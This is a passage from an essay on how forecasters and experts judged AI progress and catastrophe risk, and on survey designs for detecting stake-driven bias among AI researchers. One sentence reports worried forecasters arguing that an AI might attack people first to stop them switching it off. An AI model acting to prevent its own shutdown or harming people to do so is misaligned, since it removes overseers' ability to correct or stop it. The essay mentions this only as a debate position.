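The likelihood ratio, which is the specialists' probability divided by the superforecasters', roughly measures how strong this evidence is. It is 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad. The four results weren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this affected all of them. If they amount to a single test, someone who began with equal trust in the two groups' views of AI progress should favour the specialists by only between 2 and 4 to 1, rather than the roughly 65 to 1 that multiplying the ratios would give for independent results.

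The specialists may have been partly lucky. The tournament's experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, and that made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 320,000. The machines removed about 10,000.

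So experts may well tend to expect too much from technology in their own field, as the barber argument implies. But AI advanced faster than even the optimists predicted.

Knowledge could also explain the specialists' better record. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million. Alexander cites a leak suggesting that GPT-4 had cost $63 million. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, during the tournament, so some people at the company, who also had the largest stakes, could have told the superforecasters that their forecast was already out of date.

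Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither did better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. So although the superforecasters did poorly at predicting AI, which was speeding up, they did reasonably well on the other questions.

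### More recent forecasts

Expecting too little from AI can also lead people to underestimate its dangers. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, another of the institute's studies, experts and superforecasters thought that certain AI abilities would raise the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, but that AI wouldn't have them until at least 2030. Tests with the biosecurity group SecureBio indicated that AI already had some of these abilities. By their own estimates, the forecasters may therefore have been underestimating the present risk by up to a factor of five, although the experts also thought that safeguards could reverse most of the increase.

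In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks more than 300 experts for forecasts and compares them with those of superforecasters and the public. In the first results, from November 2025, the experts and superforecasters mostly agreed about AI progress. Where they disagreed, the experts usually expected more progress. The panel found no systematic difference between the forecasts of computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists, although economists have much less to gain from AI than people who sell it.

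However, the typical expert expected considerably slower progress than the heads of frontier AI companies had publicly predicted. The barber argument would predict this gap, since these executives have the largest stakes of anyone. But they have also seen models that nobody else has, which could also explain the gap. Most of the panel's questions are about 2030 or 2040, so we can't yet use its forecasts to tell which explanation is better. Experts have also underestimated progress often enough that their disagreement with the executives doesn't prove the executives wrong.

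### Being right about progress and being right about danger

The people who best predicted AI's progress disagree about its dangers, so we can't judge the risk simply by believing them. The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate participants were on the 38 questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

Some disagreements about catastrophe have little to do with how capable AI becomes. Sceptics in the tournament argued that millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them. Worried participants replied that an AI might attack first to prevent people from switching it off, and that it might need to succeed only once. A forecaster who correctly predicted the month of the Olympiad gold medal could still be wrong about either point.

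The superforecasters' answers also suggest that faster progress in AI would probably have raised their estimates of the risk, but not to the specialists' level. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, up from 0.225% without that assumption. The AI specialists' median rose from 2% to 6%. When the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most of them had not changed their minds.

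Waiting won't settle the matter either, as Alexander points out. Nobody would be left to compare the forecasts if AI caused extinction, and survival to 2100 would only slightly favour the superforecasters. The specialists gave a 97% chance that AI would not cause extinction by then, and the superforecasters gave 99.62%, so the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.03. Even the much larger gap in the adversarial collaboration, where the probabilities of extinction were 20% and 0.12%, would produce a ratio of just 1.25.

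The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the specialists gave it 9%.

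## How the bias could be tested and corrected

Researchers could already test whether experts' stakes affect their forecasts, even though nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100. If their stakes do affect them, experts' answers should shift when they change jobs, sell their shares or speak in public, and a survey could detect the change.

### Questioning people before and after they change jobs

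A survey taken on a single day can't show whether a frontier AI company made its staff worried or hired people who were worried already. Researchers could instead question the same people before and after they join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 doctoral students in machine learning give AI an average 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Two years later, the average has risen to 17% among the 50 who joined frontier AI companies. But it has also risen to 15% among the 150 who took other jobs, perhaps because everyone has read the same alarming news. So joining a company could account for only 2 points of the 7-point rise.

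Those 2 points could come from the new employees' shares, their colleagues or what they have learned. It would help to ask once more after people have signed a contract but before their first day, when they have a stake but no inside knowledge or new colleagues. Most of Spamann's law students had known their roles for less than an hour when they showed bias, so a stake should bias people quickly if it biases them at all. If worry jumped as soon as people signed, that would be good evidence that a stake causes alarm. If it fell, that would be good evidence that a stake causes complacency. If nothing changed until people had been at work for several months, colleagues or knowledge would be a better explanation.

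People who join AI companies differ from people who don't, so the choice of comparison group matters. The closest match would be people who accepted an offer but couldn't take it up, for instance because they failed to get a visa. There may be too few of them for a precise answer.

Researchers could also track the views of employees who sell their shares but stay in their jobs. They lose much of their financial stake but keep their colleagues and their access to unreleased models. Anthropic's stock market listing should eventually make many such sales possible. If sellers became less worried than similar colleagues who kept their shares, money would be a likely cause. But some people sell because they have lost faith in AI, so the best people to study are those who sold for an unrelated reason, such as buying a house. Finding no change wouldn't completely rule out bias, because in the experiment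 by Moore and colleagues, being on a client's side biased the advisers regardless of how they were paid.

The questions have to stay the same throughout. Kestin and Soares borrowed their extinction question from ESPAI but added a condition and had people choose a range instead of writing in a number. They list both changes among the possible reasons their audience gave much higher answers than the researchers did.

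No survey of AI researchers seems to have published a test of this kind, but two projects could run one with little extra work. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel already questions the same experts repeatedly, so it would only need to record when members change jobs or sell shares. ESPAI invites a new list of authors each time, but AI Impacts presumes that some of them remember earlier rounds. AI Impacts could link those people's answers across rounds and look up where they worked each time.

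### Rating one's own field and other people's

Another test would ask scientists in several fields to rate the dangers of their own field and of everyone else's. A simple model of the ratings is:

rating = rater effect + field effect + own-field term + random error

The rater effect is how alarmed a person is about everything. The field effect is how dangerous a field looks to the raters as a group. The own-field term is what people add to their rating when the field is their own, and it would be negative if they played down its dangers.

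Here is an invented example with two fields, rated from 0 (harmless) to 10 (extremely dangerous).

| Raters | Average rating of AI | Average rating of synthetic biology |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 8 | 3 |
| Biologists | 5 | 4 |

AI researchers rate AI 5 points more dangerous than biology, while biologists rate it only 1 point more dangerous. Without an own-field term, the two gaps would be equal. The term widens the AI researchers' gap and narrows the biologists' by the same amount, so it must be half the difference between 5 and 1, or 2 points. With the term removed, both groups would rate AI 3 points more dangerous than biology, and AI researchers would be 1 point more alarmed than biologists about both fields. Someone who compared only the two groups' ratings of AI would have attributed the whole 3-point difference to the AI researchers' attachment to their subject.

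With two fields, the model can only give an average own-field term for both, but with three or more, researchers can estimate a separate term for each. They could include volcanologists, who also gain attention from danger but rarely get rich from it. If AI researchers' own-field term were no larger than volcanologists', it would be hard to attribute the term to the money in AI. If the AI term were zero or negative, AI researchers wouldn't be overrating the danger of their own field relative to other raters. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, nuclear specialists and other experts gave the same chance of a nuclear catastrophe, which hints that the term for nuclear weapons is small.

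But a large own-field term for AI wouldn't prove that stakes bias people. AI researchers might rate AI as more dangerous because they have seen it do dangerous things that biologists haven't heard about, or because people who feared AI chose to study it. The model combines the effects of stake, selection and knowledge in the same 2 points.

Comparing people in the field who own different amounts of stock would help to separate the effect of financial stake from that of expertise. For example, suppose two engineers do the same work at the same company, but one was hired shortly before a big jump in its valuation and the other shortly after. The first may own several times as much stock, but both have tested the same models and talked to the same people. If employees with more stock gave higher estimates of the danger, that would be some evidence that a financial stake leads people to exaggerate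 it. Lower estimates would suggest that it leads people to play the danger down. If there were no difference, the amount of stock probably wouldn't matter much, though both engineers could still be biased by the need to protect their careers in AI.

### Anonymous and public answers

If experts exaggerate on purpose, they should sound more alarmed in public than in private. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of survey respondents that their answers will be published with their names, and promising the other half anonymity. Higher risk estimates from the named half would suggest exaggeration. Lower estimates would support Coxon's claim that people in AI tone down their fears for the press. Equal estimates would count against both exaggeration and toning down, but not against motivated reasoning.

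The random split matters because people choose whether to speak publicly. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considered whether people who agree to be named tend to give lower estimates. The commenter guessed that the pattern in the data might come from several small effects, including noise and respondents' knowledge of who was running the survey. Even with a random split, some people in the named half would refuse to answer, so the survey should collect everyone's main answers before mentioning publication and then ask again.

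Employees may also doubt that a survey is anonymous, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI. A survey can protect them by having each person privately toss a coin, say "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell whether a particular "yes" is truthful. Suppose 65% say yes when asked whether they think their employer's next model could cause a catastrophe. About 50% said yes because of the coin, so the other 15 percentage points came from the half who answered truthfully, which means about 30% of the staff hold that view. The method needs a large sample because half the answers carry no information.

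Researchers have collected both anonymous answers and public statements, but apparently no study has randomly assigned similar people to answer anonymously or publicly. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger kept participants anonymous by default and let them review their quotes before publication, but had no group of named participants to compare them with.

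### Finding out what non-respondents think

Non-response bias needs a different remedy, because the answers do not show what people who did not reply think. The best remedy is to pick some of these people at random and try very hard to get a reply.

Take the earlier example in which AI Impacts invites 20,000 people, 3,000 reply, and half of those hold some view, such as that AI has at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the team now picks 400 of the 17,000 non-respondents, telephones them and offers each $500 for answering a few questions. If 240 of them reply and 84 of those (35%) hold the view, the estimate for everyone invited is:

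0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 35% ≈ 37%

The original 50% was about 13 points too high. The new estimate relies on only 240 people, so chance could shift it by about 5 points either way. The follow-up would cost $120,000 in payments, slightly less than lilly's estimate of what AI Impacts paid its 2023 respondents.

The team should still report the bounds, since 160 of the 400 never answered. Those 160 represent 6,800 people, or 34% of everyone invited. The true share is about 25% if none of those 6,800 hold the view, and about 59% if all of them do. That range is still wide, but much narrower than the range of 7.5% to 92.5% before the follow-up.

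A 60% reply rate may be unrealistic. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report only three answers from their follow-up with non-respondents, although their original invitation had asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise was futile or misguided. Two answers came from highly cited AI researchers, whose dates for a 50% chance of human-level machines were on average 47 years earlier than that group's mean. The third came from someone who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, and its date was earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. These few answers did not support the worry that non-respondents would expect such machines later.

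ESPAI hasn't reported an intensive follow-up of this kind. Its reminders go to everyone, and its 2024 link collected people's reasons for not taking part, not their views on AI. AI Impacts points out that even a reason such as "I don't have time" is hard to interpret, because the person might have found time if they were more worried. It acknowledges that it could do more, for instance by paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the people who answered only for the larger sum were much less worried, the ordinary survey would be overstating the field's concern.

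### Weighting the answers

When some groups reply to a survey more often than others, researchers can weight each answer by the number of people it represents. If a tenth of a group replied, each reply counts as ten people. Müller and Bostrom published enough detail about their survey to try this. They asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do most jobs as well as a typical human, and to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe in the long run.

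| Group | Invited | Replied | People each reply represents | Mean chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended conferences on human-level AI | 111 | 72 | 1.5 | 24% |
| Attended a conference on the philosophy of AI | 88 | 43 | 2.0 | 18% |
| Highly cited AI researchers | 100 | 29 | 3.4 | 8% |
| Members of a Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 9.6 | 6% |

These figures average about 17% across the 170 replies, close to the published 18%, but about 12% when weighted by the number of people invited from each group. The two groups with the highest response rates were also the most worried. Both had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to organize, so they knew who was running the survey.

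In the weighted average, 26 Greek researchers represent 250, and weighting can't remove the bias if worried members of that association were more likely to reply than the others. Weighting also only makes the results match the invitation list, which wasn't a fair sample of everyone in AI.

AI Impacts could weight its 2023 results in the same way, using the response rates it measured for different demographic groups. For example, each woman's answer would count about one and a half times. Pew Research Center (2025) did not weight its experts' answers because it had no reliable figures for the makeup of the whole group, and it says the answers represent only the experts who responded.

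### Recording what people have at stake

Surveys usually record respondents' employers, which is a crude measure of stake. A better survey would also ask who pays their salary and research costs, whether they advise AI companies, and how much AI stock they own. People may refuse to give exact amounts, so the survey could offer broad ranges such as "none", "under $100,000" and "over $1 million". These questions should come last, so they don't remind people of their interests before they give their opinions.

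The survey would also need enough people with large stakes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, had 227 who gave a type of employer, of whom only 9 worked at frontier AI companies and 102 at universities. On a view held by about half of the experts in these two groups, the groups would have to differ by around 34 percentage points before the gap could be clearly distinguished from chance.

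Having experts state their stakes whenever they speak could make things worse, even though it seems simpler and would let listeners decide how much to discount what they hear. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that disclosure could have this effect in a 2005 experiment, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students estimated the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who could study the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the student's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

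The advisers with an interest in accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a secret interest in high estimates suggested about $20, and those whose interest the students knew about suggested about $24. The students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were less accurate and they earned less money than the students who didn't know. The experimenters thought the advisers exaggerated more after a disclosure partly because they expected a discount and partly because they felt entitled to exaggerate once they had given fair warning.

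An AI executive who begins a warning with "of course, I run an AI company" may feel the same freedom, and the audience has no good way to tell how much to discount the warning. But Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later found that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, more of them refused it if they had to disclose it. A safety researcher who knows they will have to disclose their shares might similarly sell them. With an anonymous survey, listeners don't have to guess at a correction, because analysts can compare the answers of people with different stakes.

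### Asking people who don't live by AI

Surveys could also poll people who understand AI but don't earn their living from it, such as retired researchers. But many retired researchers still care about the reputation of their life's work, and those who retired in 2021 never worked on models like today's.

Researchers could also create informed outsiders by picking engineers and statisticians at random from professional registers and paying them to study AI risk for a month, with arguments from both sides. They would get the same fee whatever they concluded. A control group would spend the month on an unrelated subject. If the first group ended up about as worried as AI researchers, knowledge would be a good explanation for the researchers' worry. If they ended up much less worried, a stake or selection would be a more likely explanation. This would improve on the Harvard event, where the audience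 had chosen to come and there was no control group.

Whoever writes the reading list can steer the result, so a committed sceptic and a committed worrier would have to agree on it, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. Some of the sceptics in that study already came close to being informed outsiders, but they were superforecasters with strong opinions, not a random sample.

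### Paying for honesty when nobody knows the answer

A survey can't pay people for accurate forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be around to collect. In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way to reward honest answers without knowing the truth. It works like this:

1. Each person answers a question, for example whether AI has at least a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe.
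2. Each person also predicts what share of respondents will give each answer.
3. Each answer earns an information score, which is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share. Prelec uses the geometric average.
4. Each person also earns a prediction score, which is higher the closer their prediction is to the actual shares.
5. The organizers pay people according to the total.

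Suppose 30% of respondents answer yes. Those who answer yes predicted, on average, that 33% would do so, and those who answer no predicted 16%, so the geometric average of all the predictions is about 20%. A yes answer scores log(30/20), or 0.41, because yes was more common than predicted. A no answer scores −0.11, because 70% answered no against a predicted 78%.

Respondents can expect to earn the most by answering honestly, because people use their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who privately believes yes will usually expect more yeses than the average respondent does. They should therefore expect yes to be surprisingly common, which would make it the best-paid answer. The same reasoning applies to someone who believes no.

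The proof assumes many respondents who start from the same background beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule and expect each other to be honest. They also have to care about the payment. An employee with $5 million in shares won't risk the value of those shares for an extra $50, though a single answer in an anonymous survey hardly affects the share price.

Leslie John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the method in a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some of the psychologists that truthful answers would increase a donation to charity. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The method can get at least a few more scientists to admit something embarrassing, but no large survey of AI researchers seems to have used it.

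Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues proposed in 2021, is simpler. The organizers split forecasters into groups that can't communicate, ask each person to predict another group's median forecast, and pay them according to how close they get. If the other group is careful and well informed, the best way to predict its forecast should be to work out the truth. On questions whose answers could be checked, the method produced forecasts about as accurate as those from people paid directly for accuracy. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it for its long-range questions.

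The method assumes that forecasters can best predict the other group's answer by estimating the true risk. This may not hold for AI, because ESPAI's 5% median is famous and could be a better guide to what the other group will say. A forecaster who thinks the risk is 1% but expects the other group to settle on 5% earns the most by answering 5%.

Both methods can discourage deliberate exaggeration, but neither can correct sincere motivated reasoning, including a bias that all the respondents share. If all the respondents' careers have convinced them that the risk is 20% when the evidence supports 2%, the truth serum rewards them for honestly reporting 20%, and reciprocal scoring rewards them for correctly predicting that the others will say 20%.

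A survey can detect some shared mistakes if a minority knows that the majority is wrong. When people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect many others to get it wrong, so "no" is more popular than predicted. Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2017 that pollsters choose the answer that is more popular than predicted instead of the most popular one. This could expose a bias among AI researchers if some of them had escaped it and recognized it in their colleagues. But people who are wrong about AI may be just as sure that everyone else is mistaken, and nobody can look up the answer.

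### What surveys have tried

The table covers the surveys of AI researchers and AI risk experts discussed above. "Apparently none" means there seems to be no published example.

| Step | Who has taken it |
|---|---|
| Hide the topic in the invitation and pay respondents | AI Impacts |
| Compare the demographics of respondents and non-respondents | AI Impacts, in 2023 |
| Follow up a random sample of non-respondents | Müller and Bostrom, with three replies |
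| Pay some people far more to measure non-response bias | Apparently none |
| Record the type of employer | Several, including *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
| Publish answers by value of shares held | Apparently none |
| Question the same people before and after they join or leave a company | Apparently none |
| Assign people at random to named or anonymous answers | Apparently none |
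| Use reciprocal scoring | The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament |
| Use the Bayesian truth serum | Apparently none |

Frontier AI companies are well placed to fill some of these gaps. Anthropic has already surveyed its employees, and it presumably knows when each joined and how much stock it gave them. It could add a question about existential risk, survey new staff before they start, and let outside researchers analyse the anonymised results. Because the company has a stake in the findings, the outside researchers would need to choose the questions and have the right to publish the results, whatever they were.
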